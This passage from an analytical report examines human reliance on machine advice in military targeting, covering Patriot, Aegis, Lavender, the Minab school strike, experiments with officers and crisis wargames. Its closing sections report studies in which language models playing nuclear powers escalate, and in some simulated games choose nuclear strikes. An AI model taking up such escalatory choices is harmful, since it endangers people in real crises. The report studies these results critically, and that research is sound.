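The Army's rule set the same default for missiles and aircraft, although it made more sense for missiles. Iraq was firing ballistic missiles at coalition forces, but its air force did not fly during the invasion. Coalition aircraft were constantly in the air, so almost any aircraft that Patriot detected was friendly. Even a fairly accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms under those conditions, just as most alerts are false when attacks are rare.

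### Two ways to divide the work

Patriot and Aegis can do nearly the same things. An operator of either system can identify each contact by hand, let the software identify it, have the software recommend targets for a person to attack, or let the software fire automatically while a person watches. But the Army chose different settings, staffing and training for Patriot than the Navy did for Aegis.

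Several qualified officers and sailors on an Aegis ship take part in identifying a contact, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. Navy training also taught them to doubt the equipment. A 1991 manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues warns that the identification equipment may be faulty and recommends sending friendly aircraft to look at a contact that does not answer. But if time is short and the correct reply does not come, the manual instructs, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

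That instruction, which dates from three years after the Vincennes incident, shows that distrusting a machine does not by itself make a crew more cautious. Navy crews were supposed to doubt a missing reply, but if they ran out of time they were to treat the aircraft as hostile, much as the Patriot crew treated the silent Tornado. A crew's default action when it cannot check may matter more than how much it trusts the machine.

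Dividing the work among more people also gives mistakes more ways to spread. On the Vincennes, each person made the F-14 label seem more certain without adding evidence. The team would have been a better safeguard if one member's job had been to compare the spoken reports with the data. Crowe similarly recommended that a senior air-defence officer confirm or reject important reports, especially ones that arrive just before the captain fires. He also wanted the large display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

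Neither approach has a clearly better record. Most observers regard both systems' long service as successful, and one incident in 1988 and two in 2003 are too few to show which service's approach was right. The cases suggest that each arrangement has its own typical failure. Patriot crews accepted the software's errors, while the Aegis crew made an error that the software's data could have corrected.

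### Lavender and Gospel

In its war in Gaza, Israel used machine advice to help select targets on a much larger scale. The Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures, and the Lavender system marks individuals as suspected militants.

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for an article in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024. They said the system had marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. Such a check cannot detect that a militant's phone has passed to another man, such as his brother.

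The Israeli military disputed this account. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts had to check independently that each target was lawful. Both accounts could be partly true, because an army can require an independent check that its officers then carry out in 20 seconds. Practice may also have varied between units and over time. Without records of how long reviews took and how often officers rejected a name, outsiders cannot tell which account describes the usual case.

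They also differ on what the army knew about errors. According to Abraham's sources, the army checked a sample of several hundred names early in the war, found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time, and then approved its wide use. The Forge cites Abraham for the 10% error rate and attributes undetected errors to automation bias. That explanation fits only part of Abraham's report, because if his sources are right, senior officers knew roughly how often the system was wrong and accepted that. Ten percent of 37,000 would be 3,700 people wrongly marked, though being on the list did not mean that Israel attacked them. An officer who approved a name after 20 seconds may have trusted Lavender too much, or may have known the error rate and done what the army asked.

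Shereshevsky (2026) argues in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that legal scholars often assume officers will defer to targeting software but rarely have evidence for it. Shereshevsky also took part in an experiment that found no automation bias in decisions to approve strikes, and is more worried about the number of targets. If a human process finds 100 lawful targets in a year and software finds 50 a day, an army can attack far more of what the law allows. Armies have often spared lawful targets partly because they lacked the capacity to find or strike them all. Software removes that limit, so destruction could increase even if every recommendation were correct and every officer trusted the software exactly as much as they should.

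### The school strike in the Iran war

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. In *Question for Hegseth* (2026), Common Dreams asked whether AI had played a part, noting that the American military had confirmed using "a variety of advanced AI tools" in the war. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), US officials said that Maven had helped to identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them.

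People briefed on the inquiry told the New York Times (2026) that the school building had once belonged to the neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. They said the preliminary findings suggested that officers at US Central Command had set the coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Two sources also told the Washington Post (2026) that the initial inquiry pointed to an American strike. Satellite images show the school and the base in one compound in 2013, and a fence and a separate entrance for the school in 2016.

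Some of the military's software had given correct warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which draws on CNN reporting, describes alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform to reverify old intelligence. CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed these alerts for "expediency". A separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes at the site, but its findings never reached the target database.

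Ignoring those alerts counts as refusing correct machine advice under the definition of the right-advice rejection rate, but the reports contain no sign that the commanders doubted the alerts. They apparently wanted targets quickly at the start of the war and chose to skip the work that the alerts required, so retraining them to trust software more would not have helped much.

No official finding shows that advice from AI caused the strike. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans. An article in Lawfare attributes the failure to the organisation, and notes that the Pentagon had earlier hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm and had planned to use AI for the same purpose. AI may still have contributed indirectly. Maven let US forces strike much faster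 than before, and analysts had not updated all the old entries before the strikes began. Software that speeds up every step except verification makes it more tempting to skip verification. This plausibly describes the pressure on the commanders, but nobody has published evidence that it explains this strike.

The evidence that could settle the question was still secret on 2 July, when the Associated Press (2026) reported that the government had released no findings more than 120 days after the attack. An independent investigator had submitted a report to Central Command in April, but commanders had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a noteworthy strike, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. One official said the investigation replaced the review and blamed the delay on failures going back years.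 The Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians had shrunk from 40 staff to nine during 2025, and officials told The Intercept (2026) that it was not allowed to examine major incidents such as Minab.

Leaked claims that the equipment was not at fault warrant some caution. In 1988, before the Vincennes report came out, Pentagon sources similarly told Time magazine that the operators were at fault, not the equipment. The tapes later supported their account on the altitude, but the same investigation also led to changes in the displays. No equivalent record is public for Minab.

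### What incidents cannot measure

Famous incidents are an unrepresentative sample of encounters with machine advice. An inquiry follows when a crew shoots down an airliner, but rarely when an operator notices a wrong label and lets the aircraft pass. Cases where people follow correct advice are even less likely to be recorded. Petrov's case is unusual because a false alarm that did no damage became public, though only years later.

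Calculating how often crews accept wrong advice requires those other cases. The two Patriot shootdowns are consistent with a rate of 100%, if the crews received only two wrong labels and acted on both, or 1%, if the system produced 200 wrong labels and the crews caught 198. Incidents can show that an error is possible and how it happened, but not how common it is or whether people would have done better without the machine.

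These incidents also make it hard to separate an individual's bias from an organisation's policy. An operator who follows Army guidance by leaving Patriot in automatic mode is not necessarily biased, and may not have judged the system's accuracy. The same is true of an officer whose commanders allow 20 seconds for each name. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether a well-informed person under the same orders would have acted differently. Better training might help if they would have, but otherwise the orders have to change.

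An order to rely on a machine can be sensible, especially against missiles that leave no time for anything else. It may also be the result of automation bias among the people who wrote it, if they overestimated the machine. Their mistake affects every crew under the order, and every Patriot battery in Iraq worked from the same doctrine. One officer's excessive trust affects only that officer's shift, and a colleague on the next shift may be more sceptical.

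## What do experiments with soldiers, cadets and officers show?

An experimenter can count cases that an accident inquiry misses, such as when people catch a system's wrong label or accept a correct one. Few researchers have run such experiments with military personnel. Some counted errors, while others measured how much officers trusted a system or how readily they approved a strike. These measures may give conflicting results, because an officer can distrust a machine in general and still follow its wrong advice.

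### The aircraft task

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a simplified military task. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using a guide to the features that distinguish the two. They practised five times with feedback and no time limit. In the ten test rounds they had 10 or 7 seconds, and the pictures hid some of the features. In most rounds, after participants gave a first answer, a supposed team member suggested one, and they could keep or change their own.

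The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Participants read either that it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or that it was still in testing. The researchers randomized whether its advice was right.

Horowitz and Kahn studied how reliance on AI depends on what people know about it, using an index of AI background based on quiz questions, familiarity with the subject and experience such as programming. In their statistical model, people with the least background changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this view, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, beginners trust it too much, and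 well-informed people trust it about as much as they should.

The 16% figure for the best-informed people is based on little data. Three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran up to 0.86, and only 25 people out of 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

People can also change a wrong answer to a right one, so the fall from 25% to 16% could mean fewer mistakes or more missed corrections. The results for people with weak practice scores who changed their answer on an algorithm's advice are more informative. The change was right about half the time for those with the least AI background and nearly 70% of the time for those with the most. This suggests that people who know more about AI are better at choosing which advice to follow, although they may also have been better at reading the pictures.

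Participants found the task hard. On average they got 53% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 50%, so many had little reason to prefer their own answer to the adviser's. Those who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

People did not generally prefer machines either. They changed their answers most often for a human analyst when the adviser had been extensively tested, but more often for the algorithm when the adviser was still in testing.

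### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where a careful participant could work out the right answer from the picture.

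| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Advice wrong, participant switched to it | 20 | 143 |
| The same, as a share of all rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Advice right, participant did not switch | 229 | 718 |
| The same, as a share of all rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

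The 3.9% and 9.0% understate how often people accept wrong advice, because about half of the rounds analysed had right advice. Better estimates of b are 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). They come from a model that uses only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI.

These rates include rounds in which a participant's first answer was already wrong, so they could not switch to that same answer when the AI suggested it. In practice, cadets answered correctly 77% of the time and the public 52%. If first answers in the test were equally accurate, then in 100 rounds with wrong advice, cadets would have abandoned a correct answer in about 8 of the 77 rounds they started with one, or 11%. The public would have done so in about 18 of 52, or 35%. These figures are rough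 because the test rounds had time limits and the practice rounds did not, but they suggest that members of the public who started with a correct answer were about three times as likely as cadets to abandon it after wrong advice.

The figures for rejecting correct advice have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for the public, and conclude that it was much more common than automation bias in both groups. Their analysis appears to include every easier round with AI advice, although they write that they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. The 236 cadets played five easier rounds each, and 44% of those rounds had AI advice, which gives about 519 rounds, almost exactly the 516 analysed. The same calculation for the public gives about 1,580, close to the 1,592 analysed.

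If so, many of the people counted as averse had been right from the start, and were right to keep their answers. The advice would have been correct in about 258 of the cadets' rounds, and in 229 of those, or 89%, the cadet did not switch. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, so they are unlikely to have started with a wrong answer and refused correction in anything like 89% of the rounds with correct advice.

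The 44% is therefore not the rate at which participants rejected correct advice, and it does not show that the two groups were equally averse to the AI. If cadets' first answers were right more often, fewer of their 229 rounds were real refusals. Cadets may have been better than the public at accepting correct advice as well as at resisting wrong advice. Settling this would require the number of rounds in which the participant's first answer was wrong and the AI was right.

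### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that cadets did better because of their military education and exposure to AI, but say they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI, and its theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine". Fourteen percent of the cadets answered both AI quiz questions correctly, compared with 0.3% of respondents in the nine-country survey. Cadets were more likely than the public to see beneficial uses for AI, but also more worried about its dangers. They tended to disagree that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public tended to agree.

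But knowledge of AI doesn't explain the gap very well. In the statistical model of rounds with wrong advice, participants with more AI background or more favourable attitudes to AI were no less likely to follow the advice. Being at West Point was the only factor that made a significant difference. If training is the cause, it probably works through something the AI questions didn't measure, such as practice in making decisions under pressure.

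Skill at the task is the most obvious rival explanation. A cadet who can see that an aircraft is friendly has a good reason to reject advice that it is hostile, but a member of the public who is nearly guessing does little worse, on average, by following the advice, and it is hard to call that bias.

The model adjusts for practice scores, and the gap remains. But five rounds are a poor test of skill, since someone who is right 77% of the time will get three or fewer out of five right about a third of the time. The adjustment therefore probably removes only part of the effect of skill. In the nine-country survey, each extra right answer in practice went with a drop of about 1.5 percentage points in how often people changed their answer after AI advice. Cadets averaged 1.25 more right answers than the public, which by this rough estimate would explain about 2 points of the 9-point difference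 between the two groups. Even if the true effect is twice as large, skill would leave much of that difference unexplained.

The two surveys also took place three years apart, in 2022 and 2025, as chatbots came into everyday use. Kahn and colleagues think this matters little because the task does not depend on knowledge of technology and the average person still knows little about AI. Yet Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a little knowledge of AI makes people rely on it more. A public sample from 2025 might have followed more wrong advice than the one from 2022, or less if people had come to expect chatbots to make things up.

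The cadets were also all at an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. West Point selects its students, and the cadets who took part were the 45% who volunteered when their course director invited them. They also had reason to take the task seriously, since identifying aircraft resembles work they might one day do. None of the comparisons separates the effect of West Point's teaching from the effect of its admissions.

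The best evidence for the training explanation is how cadets responded to the description of the adviser. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was described as an AI (6.5%) or a human (6.1%) made almost no difference. Neither description had much effect on the public, who changed their answers 11.7% of the time for a well-tested adviser and 11.4% for one still in testing. The summary tables in the same paper give overall rates about twice as high for both groups, so the pattern is more reliable than the percentages themselves.

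West Point tries to teach cadets to pay attention to a system's testing record, which is a sensible habit. In this experiment, though, cadets who trusted the adviser more when it was described as well tested were relying on a description unrelated to its accuracy, because the researchers chose right and wrong advice at random under both descriptions. Officers with the same habit would be well protected against a poor system if its testing record were described honestly, but more exposed than the public if the description were flattering. Training officers to use test results therefore works only if the armed forces publish reliable ones.

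The difference between AI and human advisers was small. If cadets follow a human analyst's wrong advice about as often as a machine's, their errors may come from ordinary deference to a colleague. The crew of the Vincennes made a mistake of that kind. Such deference could affect a commander in the same way as automation bias, but replacing the machine with a human analyst would not remove it.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

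In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky studied a task closer to approving air strikes than the cadets' task of identifying drawings of aircraft. They built a detailed replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *AI for Military Support*, reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage.

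The University of Haifa's project outline, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes a survey in which personnel assess intelligence about a target, supplied by either AI or human analysts. The researchers thought personnel might defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or avoid it because of its limitations and because it is unclear who is accountable for its mistakes. According to Shereshevsky, personnel approved strikes more readily when a human analyst had supplied the intelligence.

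The experiment compares similar strikes with different sources, so it is good evidence that the source changed people's decisions. It is weaker evidence about whether they decided well, because Shereshevsky describes how often people approved strikes but mentions no correct answers to compare their decisions with.

For example, suppose officers approve 70 of 100 strikes that human analysts propose and 60 of 100 that software proposes, and ten proposals in each batch identify the wrong person. The officers might have refused ten more of the software's proposals because they caught all ten of its mistakes. Or those ten extra refusals might all have been of correct proposals, while the officers approved every mistake, which would make their wrong-advice acceptance rate 100%. The approval rates are the same in both cases.

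Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but only in the sense that people did not defer to the machine more than to human analysts. They could have trusted both too much, so the finding doesn't refute the accounts of officers in Gaza spending 20 seconds on each name. Those accounts concern how carefully officers checked a long list of targets during a war, and a survey cannot easily recreate that pressure.

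Being more careful about strikes that could kill many civilians is reasonable, since a mistake would do more harm. Whether it is reasonable to demand more from software than from a human analyst depends on which of them is more accurate.

The second experiment tested whether giving participants more detailed information would remove the gap between AI and human sources, and it did. A reader of the paper, commenting under Schneier's post, describes the added information as three points of source data for each strike. The result suggests that people may have been more averse to unexplained advice than to machines. An officer can assume that a human analyst has looked at the evidence and could answer questions about it, but can't assume the same of software that gives only a recommendation.

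Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky also found that the explanations encouraged more thoughtful evaluation of the software's advice. This is promising, but greater acceptance is an improvement only if the additional recommendations people accept are mostly correct. Explanations can also make wrong advice more convincing, as the heat maps did for radiologists. An army that added explanations and measured only how often officers accepted the software's advice could miss an increase in errors.

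The same commenter reports that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If so, approval partly measures how much people wanted to strike, and changing the software is unlikely to alter that desire.

### Australian trainee officers and the ignored labels

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues in Australia ran a smaller experiment in which the decisions did have right answers. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, they showed 81 trainee officers 12 short video clips each. The trainees played gunners protecting a reconnaissance team from 500 metres away. A stranger appeared in each clip, and the trainee had to decide whether to shoot, which they did by moving a crosshair and clicking. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire only if they had positively identified hostile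 intent. Shooting was right if, for example, the stranger aimed a rifle at friendly forces, and wrong if the stranger was holding a camera or a phone.

Some clips had correct labels, some had incorrect ones, and the rest had none. The labels resembled those that object-recognition software puts on a video feed. The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether trainees decided correctly. Dobos and colleagues conclude that trainees relied mainly on what they could see for themselves. They point out that optimists and pessimists about military AI both assume that soldiers will pay attention to it.

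The trainees needed little help in one of the two series of clips, where they made the right decision about 95% of the time without it. In the other, the published coefficients, read as an ordinary logistic model, imply that they decided correctly in about 93% of the sharper clips with a rifle but only 29% of those with a camera, meaning that they shot most of the people holding cameras. Correct labels could have prevented many of those mistakes but did not measurably help.

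The trainees therefore resemble the officer in the first section who rejects everything, since they made few errors by following wrong advice and many by neglecting right advice. This is better evidence of harmful aversion than the West Point figure, because these trainees often needed the help. But they may have neglected the advice without distrusting it, because trainees who were watching the stranger's hands and the crosshair may not have read the labels at all.

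The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The 81 trainees made 972 decisions in total, which the researchers divided among four separate models. For the sharper clips in the harder series, the margin of error on the effect of correct labels is about plus or minus ten percentage points when a trainee has a 50% chance of being right.

The briefing may also have influenced the result. The researchers told trainees that the labels could be wrong, and they suspect that this led some to ignore the labels completely. Telling people when the labels tend to be wrong, for instance in poor light or with small objects, would be more useful because they would then know when to check them.

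### What senior officers trust

Cadets and trainees are years away from commanding large forces. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the American armed forces draw future generals and admirals. Most respondents were between 36 and 55 years old.

Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, which varies many features of an imaginary product at once to find out which ones affect people's opinions. In October 2023, each officer read descriptions of a large war against an equally strong enemy in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the system's purpose, precision and autonomy, the number of civilians killed and soldiers saved, and who regulated it. The officers then rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

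Officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 for systems that shared control with a human and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. Officers trusted manually controlled systems less than those with shared control, so more human control did not always increase trust. They preferred AI for gathering intelligence or protecting forces to AI for strikes, and they trusted it more if it was subject to international regulation. Whether the system worked on the ground, in the air or in space made no clear difference, nor did whether China and Russia had it too.

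Civilian deaths had the largest effect. Trust was 0.31 lower at the highest level of deaths than at the lowest, a difference almost three times as large as that between the lowest and highest levels of precision. The officers' ratings therefore seem to reflect whether they approved of using a system, as well as whether they would believe its output. A very accurate system can kill many civilians if commanders use it to attack targets in a city. An officer might give such a system a low rating and still accept every target it identifies.

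Lushenko argues that the results contradict claims that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. They do show that officers have discriminating opinions about AI. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," which, taken literally, is algorithm aversion. But no officer in the experiment received a recommendation, right or wrong, so it cannot show what they would do with one. The West Point results suggest that inferring this from opinions is risky. Cadets scored slightly higher than the public on general trust in AI, 0.61 against 0.59, but followed its wrong advice less than half as often.

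*Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of robot and human advisers on military moral dilemmas, has a similar limitation. Participants questioned whether a machine had any moral authority, and none reported following its advice blindly. But people who follow wrong advice usually find it convincing at the time, so they would not say they had followed it blindly.

### Why the findings differ

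The results of these experiments differ mostly because participants had different tasks and researchers counted different things. The experiments are sometimes cited as if some found automation bias and others refuted it.

| Study | What people did | What researchers measured | Error rates possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Identified aircraft | Changing an answer after advice | Partly |
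| Kahn and colleagues | Identified aircraft | Switching to wrong advice; not switching to right advice | Yes for wrong advice, no for right advice |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Approved or refused strikes | Approval by source | No known right answer |
| Dobos and colleagues | Decided whether to shoot | Correct decisions with and without labels | Yes, but imprecise |
| Lushenko | Rated imaginary systems | Stated trust | No |

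People seem to follow machines more when they cannot check the answer themselves. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants in a simulated drone war decided whether ambiguous images showed enemies or civilians. An AI agent then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants often reversed their decision when it disagreed. The Australian trainees, by contrast, could watch a stranger for up to 20 seconds and ignored the labels. Similarly, people doing the aircraft task in the nine-country survey changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, although those rounds always came last, so tiredness may have contributed.

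High stakes do not reliably make people sceptical of machines. Israeli personnel were most averse to AI when a strike threatened many civilians. But participants in the drone experiment were reminded that children could suffer and die if they made a mistake, and they still deferred to an agent whose opinions were random. The task was not meant to resemble real target identification, so the result is weak evidence of how often trained analysts would do the same, but it is evidence against assuming that people will resist a machine whenever lives are at risk.

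The consequences of refusing advice may be more important. An officer who rejects a proposed strike usually leaves things as they are, and can often ask for more intelligence and strike later. An officer who rejects a warning of incoming missiles may lose the ship or the base. Caution therefore favours rejecting a proposed strike but acting on a warning. The aversion in *Black Box Warfare* may be a poor guide to how the same personnel would treat a warning, which is the kind of advice most likely to start a crisis. None of these experiments tested warnings of attack, or what happens when a system gives no advice. The West Point design could not detect omission errors, because participants who received no advice had no chance to reconsider.

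In the aircraft task, the machine's advice was wrong about half the time, far more often than an army would tolerate in a system it relied on, and participants used the machine for only a few minutes. In earlier experiments, people checked a machine's advice less when it had nearly always been right. An officer who has seen a warning system perform well for a year may therefore accept its errors more often than the cadets did (8.3%).

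Rank and experience could raise or lower the rate. In some civilian studies, experienced professionals resist wrong advice better, but senior officers are further from the raw data and have less opportunity to check it. The cadets were future lieutenants looking at the evidence themselves. A theatre commander who reads a summary of it would be more like the participants in the drone experiment, who had nothing clear to check the machine against.

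## Do wargames show that machines change how crises escalate?

A wargame puts players in an invented conflict and records what they decide and often how they argue about it. Researchers use wargames because serious crises are rare and no two states have fought a nuclear war with each other. The results can influence policy. Proud Prophet, an American game in 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), the game helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

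In some recent wargames about AI, people make the decisions and have machines among their weapons or tools. In others, language models play every side. A few researchers have given people and models the same scenario and compared their choices. Only games with human players can measure automation bias, and most of those were not designed to do so.

### People playing with machines

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether the presence of a crew explains such differences. Twenty-eight players in seven teams acted as planning staff at a regional air operations centre. In the scenario, a fictional state had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft, and each team had 30 minutes to recommend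 a response to a senior commander. Four teams were told that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three were told that it was a plane with a crew of four, who had all died.

All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, but none of the teams that lost a drone did. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one officer said. The drone teams preferred measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and shows of force.

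Four teams are too few to show how often military staffs would strike over the loss of a drone. If half of all such teams would strike, a group of four would all hold back about one time in 16. The contrast between the groups is stronger evidence. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have struck regardless, random assignment would put all three in the crewed-aircraft group only one time in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US officers, who chose harsher responses to the loss of a crewed aircraft even when the pilot survived.

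Machines can therefore change escalation by changing what a state loses in an attack. But no software advised the players, so the result isn't evidence about automation bias. It is more useful as evidence about lower-level command, because the players were military staff far below the president. Lin-Greenberg notes that such people can also commit a leader to a course of action by acting without permission. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Soviet officers shot down an American aircraft without Moscow's approval, which nearly led to US strikes on Cuba.

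Delegating decisions to machines carries a different risk. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to signal resolve. A player who lets a system act on its own, like a Patriot crew in automatic mode, has no recommendation to consider before it acts. Wong and colleagues call their report exploratory, and one game can show only that such escalation is possible.

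The games in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* varied what players knew about an opponent's AI. In the 2023 games, 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience played a state whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival. Some players received an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, while others knew only that it had them. This information made no statistically significant difference to their opening strategy, the parts of the rival's military network they targeted or the nuclear risk they perceived. After the rival launched widespread conventional strikes, however, players who knew less about its AI chose a stronger conventional response.

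That last result could easily be due to chance. CSIS reports tests of about six outcomes. Even if knowledge of the rival's AI had no effect, at least one of six independent tests would look significant about a quarter of the time. The players also discussed the crisis in groups, so their 29 answers were not independent. CSIS suggests that the main danger probably lies in how people interact with algorithms during a crisis, but its games did not vary the advice players received from their own side's software.

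The Hoover Institution at Stanford came closer to testing reliance. In *AI GONE AWRY Game*, Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas asked participants to decide how to use a new AI tool as tensions rose between the United States and China over Taiwan. The game ran from August 2023 to November 2024. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports results from what appears to be the same game, with 214 national security experts in 48 teams.

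The teams advised the US president on a standoff between an American carrier group and many small Chinese militia boats, and recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. The researchers told some teams that the weapon was very accurate and others that it was not, and they varied how well its crew was trained. Neither had a detectable effect on the teams' recommendations. In the second half of the game, the president used the weapon regardless of their advice, and it misfired and killed Chinese militia members. The teams' next recommendations did depend on whether China then tried to escalate.

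A team with calibrated trust would normally give a less accurate weapon less freedom, so the lack of an effect could indicate poor calibration. It could also mean that teams restricted the weapon so tightly that its accuracy hardly mattered. With about 24 teams in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two percentages could be as large as 28 percentage points. The result still contrasts with Lushenko's survey, in which senior officers said they trusted precise systems more.

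Since 2025, military and intelligence staff have also played games with AI assistants:

- Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a November 2025 exercise at the US Army's staff college in which AI increased the output of novice planners and helped them apply doctrine.
- *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), published in the CIA's journal, describes games in which intelligence officers try out AI assistants and report what works best.
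- In a US Air Force experiment, the best of several AI tools planned faster than military professionals and made fewer errors, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026).

These trials mainly test whether the tools are useful. No published study of a crisis game seems to report how often players followed wrong advice or rejected correct advice.

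### Language models playing alone

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, the model playing a country chose from 27 actions, which ranged from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, which began with no conflict, an invasion or a cyberattack. They ran each model ten times in each scenario.

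Even without an initial conflict, all five models escalated at first, and none significantly de-escalated over the 14 days in any scenario. Their use of nuclear weapons varied much more:

| Model, in the scenario with no initial conflict | Nuclear share of all actions | Average nuclear actions per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0 |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.20% | 0.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.21% | 1.2 |
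| GPT-4 base model | 7.08% | 20.4 |

Only 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear, but that averages more than one per simulation, because the eight countries took almost 600 actions in each. The GPT-4 base model was not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, and Rivera and colleagues note that it doesn't represent the models companies release. All five models are now several generations old.

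In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for minerals and the fear of a first strike. Each turn, each side announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

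Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

The 95% figure probably overstates nuclear use slightly. It appears to count every game that reached the level of a limited nuclear strike or higher, and two of the higher levels are threats against cities rather than strikes. Payne mentions three times when a player made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

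The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was bigger, so a side that backed down while its opponent pressed on lost territory. Threats against cities had their full effect on territory only after someone had used a nuclear weapon. Models in the first-strike scenario were told that "Success requires decisive nuclear action", and those in the alliance scenario were warned that backing down would drive allies away. The models' lack of concessions under these conditions is weak evidence that they would refuse to compromise in a real crisis.

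Payne answers a related criticism, that the scenarios imitated the Cold War, by noting that the models behaved very differently under the same instructions. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. GPT-5.2 rarely reached nuclear use in games without a deadline, but always did in games with one. These results are good evidence that models differ and that context affects them. They don't show that 95% is a natural rate of nuclear use for language models, because every game used the same scoring system. Even the effect of deadlines is uncertain, since the scenarios with deadlines also tended to have more extreme stakes.

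League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a very different result with different rules. Their AI players controlled two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute, set their own goals and described their moves in their own words instead of picking from a menu. They avoided war, and avoided it again after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

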